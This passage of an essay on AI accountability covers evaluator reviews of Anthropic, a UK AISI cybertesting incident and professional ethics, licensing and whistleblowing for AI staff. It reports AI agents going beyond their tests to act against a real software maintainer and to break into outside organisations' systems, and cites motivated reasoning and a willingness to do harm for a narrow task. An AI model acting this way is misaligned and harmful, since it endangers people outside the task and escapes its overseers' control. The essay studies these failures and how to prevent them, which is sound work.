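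Even so, the public learned something it could not have learned from Anthropic. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version added a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the normal rate of progress. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

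In each of these reviews, METR criticises Anthropic's reasoning or candour but accepts that the risk is low. An honest and accurate evaluator would write such reviews if the risk was low, but so might one that wanted to look tough without losing access. METR's published criticisms are good evidence that it isn't simply selling approval. It would be stronger evidence if METR rejected a developer's main conclusion and was still invited back.

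### People outside the test

In July 2026, some AI agents acted against real people and organisations while AISI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm.

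The institute had a good reason to test the model under permissive conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to find out what attackers could do with such models, so it gave the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. But Out-Law notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

The maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. AISI and Anthropic could agree on who would pay for the test or see the results, but no agreement between them could release either from its duties to him. Most of what they owed him was the general duty not to endanger others. Their roles made that duty more demanding, because they had chosen to run a powerful model without its usual safeguards, and nobody outside the test could have known to guard against it.

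AISI therefore owed outsiders a test environment that would contain the agents, and supervision close enough to stop them quickly if containment failed. After detecting the activity, it declared an incident, ended the tests and published an account of its failure. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated. That is a weak excuse for an evaluator, whose job is to discover unanticipated behaviour. AISI (2026) has since adopted a suitably strict standard, under which the environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

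Anthropic owed the institute a frank warning about how the model might behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this incident and some earlier ones partly on poor operational security. It also blames two tendencies of the company's models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that Anthropic had described both in documents published with previous models. Those descriptions gave evaluators a reason to take more care, but Anthropic still had a duty to correct the tendencies and to point them out to anyone about to run a model without safeguards.

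The earlier incidents occurred in tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic notified everyone affected, but the victims of the January break-in were not warned for more than six months because nobody had searched the transcripts that recorded it.

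## Do the duties fall on the company or on the people who work there?

A company can have a duty even though each of its employees has some reason to think the duty is someone else's. Anthropic owed the victims of the January break-in an earlier warning, but it is hard to name an employee who owed them one. No one person could have read 481 million transcripts, and any engineer might reasonably have assumed that another team was checking them.

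### How a company can owe what its staff do not

In *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, Stephanie Collins defines a collective agent as a group of people with a rational procedure for making decisions together. A company, unlike a crowd on a beach, is a collective agent. It can weigh evidence, choose and revise its aims, and do things that no member could do alone, such as recalling a product.

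A company's decision can also differ from what most of its decision-makers think, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release the drug-checking tool. They agree to release it only if the tests were adequate and doctors will catch the remaining errors.

| Manager | Were the tests adequate? | Will doctors catch the errors? | Should we release? |
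|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each condition separately, both conditions pass two to one and the company releases the tool, even though two of the three managers oppose releasing it. Each manager may have answered honestly and competently. The fault lies in the procedure, and the company should have had a better one.

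Some philosophers deny that companies are moral agents, because everything a company does is done by some person. On their view, a company's duty is shorthand for the duties of its people. But even if companies have duties of their own, staff have to carry them out. If the company must warn the hospital, the tester has to report the fault, her manager has to pass the report on, and the chief executive has to make sure someone's job includes telling customers. If the manager withholds the report, the company has failed even though the tester did what her job required.

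### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed, what she knew and what she could have done. He rejected the easy solutions of giving all the responsibility to the person at the top, who may have known nothing, or spreading it over everyone, so that nobody in particular has to answer.

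Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in the 1990s. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Programming errors, poor testing, the lack of hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and the manufacturer's misplaced confidence in the machine all contributed to the accidents. Nissenbaum warned that the lack of a single culprit doesn't mean nobody is to blame, since several people can each be at fault.

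In *AI's moral architects*, an interview published by Maastricht University, the ethicist Tricia Griffin discusses a more recent case, the Dutch child benefits scandal that brought down Mark Rutte's government in 2021. An algorithm had rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Griffin points out that people set the algorithm's parameters, yet the public debate never included them. She would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives, but would still expect engineers to account for their choices.

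### A duty to change the job

Collins thinks staff are usually right to do as they are told. In an organisation of more than 150 people, nobody can know what everyone else is doing, so a tester who trusts another team to warn the customer is relying on a system that normally works. The tester loses that excuse if she learns that the other team is not doing its part, or that the whole organisation has gone wrong. Collins gives Australia's largest banks as an example of whole organisations going wrong. A royal commission found that they had charged fees to dead customers and forged signatures, and it blamed a culture of "dishonesty and greed" rather than a few bad employees.

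Three kinds of demand can apply to someone in such an organisation. Fundamental demands come from the organisation's purpose. A bank exists to provide satisfactory financial services, so its advisers must give sound advice. Imposed demands come from other people, such as a manager who sets a sales target that an adviser can meet only by steering clients into risky investments. Derived demands are what the fundamental ones require in the circumstances. Collins derives a duty for this adviser to challenge the target by raising it with her superiors or, in extreme cases, by going public, so whistleblowing can be part of her job.

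Collins identifies an organisation's purpose by asking what it could not lose without becoming a different organisation, whatever its executives say. That question is easier to answer for a bank than for an AI developer. Collins argues that even if a company exists only to make money, profit-seeking is legitimate only within a system that forbids lying, forgery and theft, so these prohibitions are part of every job in the company. She adds that a company capable of considering moral limits must respect them, and that its staff inherit this duty through their roles.

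Even if those limits come from general morality, as Simmons would say, the tester can use Collins's view to answer a manager who says that safety is not her job. She can object as a tester, by refusing to sign the test report or insisting on another round of testing.

### What AI staff say

Many people who build AI systems notice ethical problems but don't know where to take them. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) reports on interviews with 40 engineers, data scientists and researchers around the world between February and October 2022. In the previous five years, 27 of them had been unsure of the ethical thing to do with a data set or model. Fifteen had gone, or would go, to colleagues for help and 11 to managers, while nine had nowhere to turn. Only one would ask the people the system affected. None had consulted, or would consult, a code of ethics,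 although nearly 100 existed for AI.

Most participants had some power to act. Seventeen said they could pause a project or withdraw a component to investigate a possible harm, and another 13 could take the matter to a manager. Seven said they had no such authority. The sample is small and probably overrepresents people who care about ethics, since the participants had agreed to talk about it.

*Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews from 2019 and 2020 with 40 people who worked on predictive tools for American health care. Some played down the harms or their own part in them. The researchers sorted their reasons into eight types, including that existing care was worse, that regulation would prevent harm, and that the doctor makes the final decision. The last reason would not excuse the makers of the drug-checking tool, because a doctor who reads that the tool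 has checked a prescription may decide not to check it herself.

A largely separate group accepted responsibility. One of them, a data scientist who had worked on software that judges insurance claims, said the client's managers did not understand the statistical threshold involved. The data scientist therefore decided whether the software would err towards paying claims or refusing them. But few interviewees described doing anything to prevent harm, and one said with resignation that "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do." The interviewers had not asked directly about responsibility, so people who never mentioned it may still have felt it.

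Programmers split large systems into modules so that each person can work on one part without understanding the rest, which helps to explain the distance. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees regularly acknowledged harms but thought that others in the supply chain should deal with them. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, and thought the client who deployed the result should deal with any bias. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality products for defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects."

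All but one of the 27 were men, and the researchers found some of them through their contacts, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. It does suggest that ethics checklists disappoint because they may require an engineer to foresee every use of a component that thousands of strangers will adapt. Widder and Nafus would rather build on existing working relationships. For example, the engineer might ask the team that receives her component what it needs to know, and tell it what she hasn't tested.

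Staff may also hesitate because they are unsure what is right. In *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) describes work in which there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. The paper draws on interviews with AI engineers and similar staff, 55 in 2020 and 43 in 2023. A person in that position needs somebody to think it through with, not just more courage.

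Deadlines leave little time for that. In the survey *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 software workers who answered a question about meeting deadlines said that prioritising them interfered with ethical considerations. The sample is tiny, but other research has found similar obstacles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff and found that limited training and uneven support from employers were still substantial barriers.

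In a 1999 essay, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined a railway official, J, who scheduled trains conscientiously and had learned not to ask what they carried. Under a dictatorship, the trains carried munitions and later Jews on their way to extermination camps. J later said, truthfully, that he had not known and that it was not his place to know. MacIntyre held him responsible anyway, because J had helped make himself a person who did not ask. People can avoid becoming like J only if they see themselves as more than their roles and have others who will question how they act in those roles.

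Griffin, Green and Welie apply this to AI staff in *Excuses, excuses* (2025), which also uses Applbaum's work on roles. They conclude that the people in existing interview studies see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but have no community to scrutinise their choices. Griffin says that when engineers present their models at conferences, the models get only technical scrutiny.

### The case for a profession

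A profession could supply that community. The philosopher Michael Davis argued this in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Robert Lund, their vice-president, agreed until a senior colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He changed his recommendation, and seven astronauts died the next day.

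Davis argues that Lund should have gone on thinking like an engineer because a professional code is an agreement among practitioners. Most engineers would rather not endanger anyone, but an engineer who is alone in refusing unsafe work may lose her job to someone less scrupulous. If all of them follow the same code, her employer can't easily find a replacement who will do what she would not. Each engineer therefore gains from the others' restraint, and someone who claims the benefits of being an engineer while ignoring the code treats the others unfairly.

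This is a version of Hart's principle of fair play, so it does not explain what Lund owed the astronauts, but it explains why he could reasonably have held out, since he could have expected other engineers to back him.

AI staff have no agreement of this kind that they can count on one another to keep. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, has had a code since 1972, but none of Griffin's interviewees turned to it. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes making the arrangement compulsory. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products and could lose their livelihood if they fell below shared technical and ethical standards. Her leading example is the hundreds of AI tools that appeared early in the Covid pandemic, some of them built, tested and deployed within four weeks. Later reviews found basic errors and judged none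 of the tools ready for patients. She argues that such work would be malpractice in a licensed profession.

Licensing requires a definite body of knowledge to examine people on, which is hard to specify for AI staff because they come from computer science, statistics, physics and linguistics, and their methods change quickly. In 1999 the ACM opposed licensing software engineers as premature. American states later offered a professional examination in software engineering, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it in six years. A narrower licence for people who approve medical tools would be easier to design, because there is more agreement on how to test those tools.

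Licensing is meant to keep out incompetent people, but an expensive qualification would also exclude capable ones and could end small open projects. Existing members of the profession might set the requirements to protect their own salaries. A newer difficulty is that a licensed engineer may now approve large amounts of code written by a coding agent. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) proposes research on whether people who work with these agents become less likely to notice ethical issues, and whether labelling a change as the agent's work affects how carefully they review it.

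Employers' power over their staff is an objection to a voluntary code, but it also partly supports requiring a licence. Griffin says that, without collective organisation, companies can go "ethics shopping" for staff who will do what others refuse. If the law required a licensed engineer's signature before release, a company would have fewer people to choose from, though it could still promote the most compliant. Staff can sometimes act together without a licence, as those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did, but a joint statement gives a tester little protection from her own manager.

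### Do codes and professional identity change conduct?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional software developers. About half learned that their imaginary employer's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the answers.

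One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write software that cheats a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it. With groups this small, the study would probably have missed the effect if the code had changed one mind in ten. The study also compared the code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with no appeal at all. Still, the result does not support the hope that publishing a code will change much by itself. Stories may work better, since none of the 19 students who recalled the Volkswagen scandal would write the software, though those students may have been more conscientious to begin with.

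Professional identity could even make conduct worse. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal tested this in 2014 with 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks, according to a University of Zurich summary. Some answered questions about their work and the rest about their leisure. They then tossed coins in private and reported the results, and could gain up to $200 by lying. The leisure group reported 51.6% winning tosses and the work group 58.2%, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. If nobody reported a win as a loss, the leisure group lied about roughly 3% of its losing tosses and the work group about 16%. Answering questions about work did not make 133 people from other industries less honest.

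Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with 1,282 people, 768 of them bankers, in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019). They found some dishonesty, but reminding bankers of their work did not significantly increase it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) adds that the team approached 27 institutions and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Banks with a bad culture had good reason to decline, as Cohn and his colleagues pointed out. The original result may therefore hold for some banks and not others, and neither study shows how AI staff would behave.

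Better evidence for an oath comes from the Netherlands, where everyone in the financial sector must swear one. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent auditors to confront 201 financial advisers with a conflict of interest. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor referred directly to their oath. The study observed behaviour at work rather than collecting questionnaire answers, but since all the advisers had sworn the oath, it shows only the effect of being reminded of it, not of swearing it. Customers can give that reminder only if they know the oath exists. In Gujarat, changing how audit firms were chosen and paid made the same firms far more truthful without any oath.

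### Refusing, resigning and warning others

Griffin describes three ways an engineer can respond to an unethical request: resigning, whistleblowing, or "malicious compliance", which means doing the job badly or pretending that it is technically impossible. Malicious compliance may prevent harm in an emergency, but it deceives colleagues and leaves the decision in place for someone else to carry out. If the engineer refuses openly, the company at least learns of the objection.

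Employees who object from inside can change a company's policy. When OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, Saunders noticed that the draft did not rule out releasing a model that the company rated a critical danger. He and several others argued for a commitment not to release such a model unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI added one. But the chief executive kept the final decision, and Saunders later resigned. By his account, many or all of the people who had spoken up in that discussion eventually left.

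Saunders advises staff to watch for signs that they can no longer keep to their principles, such as managers withholding important information or bad decisions going uncorrected. He thinks leaving is then the safest default. Leaving ends a person's own contribution, but it may also remove the last objector, and someone who leaves silently has not warned anybody. A tester who knows about the drug-checking fault still owes the hospital a warning after she resigns.

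The philosopher Richard De George argues that staff may go public if the product threatens serious harm and they have tried their manager and the other internal channels. They must do so if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. Davis objects that real whistleblowers can rarely expect to prevent much harm. He instead bases the duty on complicity, so that someone must speak out if she believes her own work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. That covers the tester, whose results the company is using to sell the tool. It is less likely to cover an engineer in a modular organisation, who may sincerely not see how her component contributes.

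Employees who speak up can lose a lot of money. When Saunders left OpenAI, the company was asking departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they criticised it. It kept the agreements secret from current staff and began to withdraw them only after they became public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Saunders, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop such agreements, provide an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct and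 many of the risks were not yet illegal.

Some of this is now law in California. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or their superiors. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not cover reports to the press, or a danger as limited as the drug-checking fault. Britain's older whistleblowing law is broader in one respect, since it can protect a worker who reports a danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

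Companies can promise more than the law requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise by Elon Musk's company xAI to let staff report breaches of its safety framework anonymously and without retaliation. The paper criticises the promise for giving little detail, and xAI could also withdraw it.

How much a person must risk depends partly on what she stands to lose. A senior researcher with savings and other offers has a weaker excuse for silence than a junior engineer whose visa depends on her job. The company owes both a safe way to report faults, because it can hardly meet its own duty to warn the hospital if the people who find the faults are afraid to mention them.
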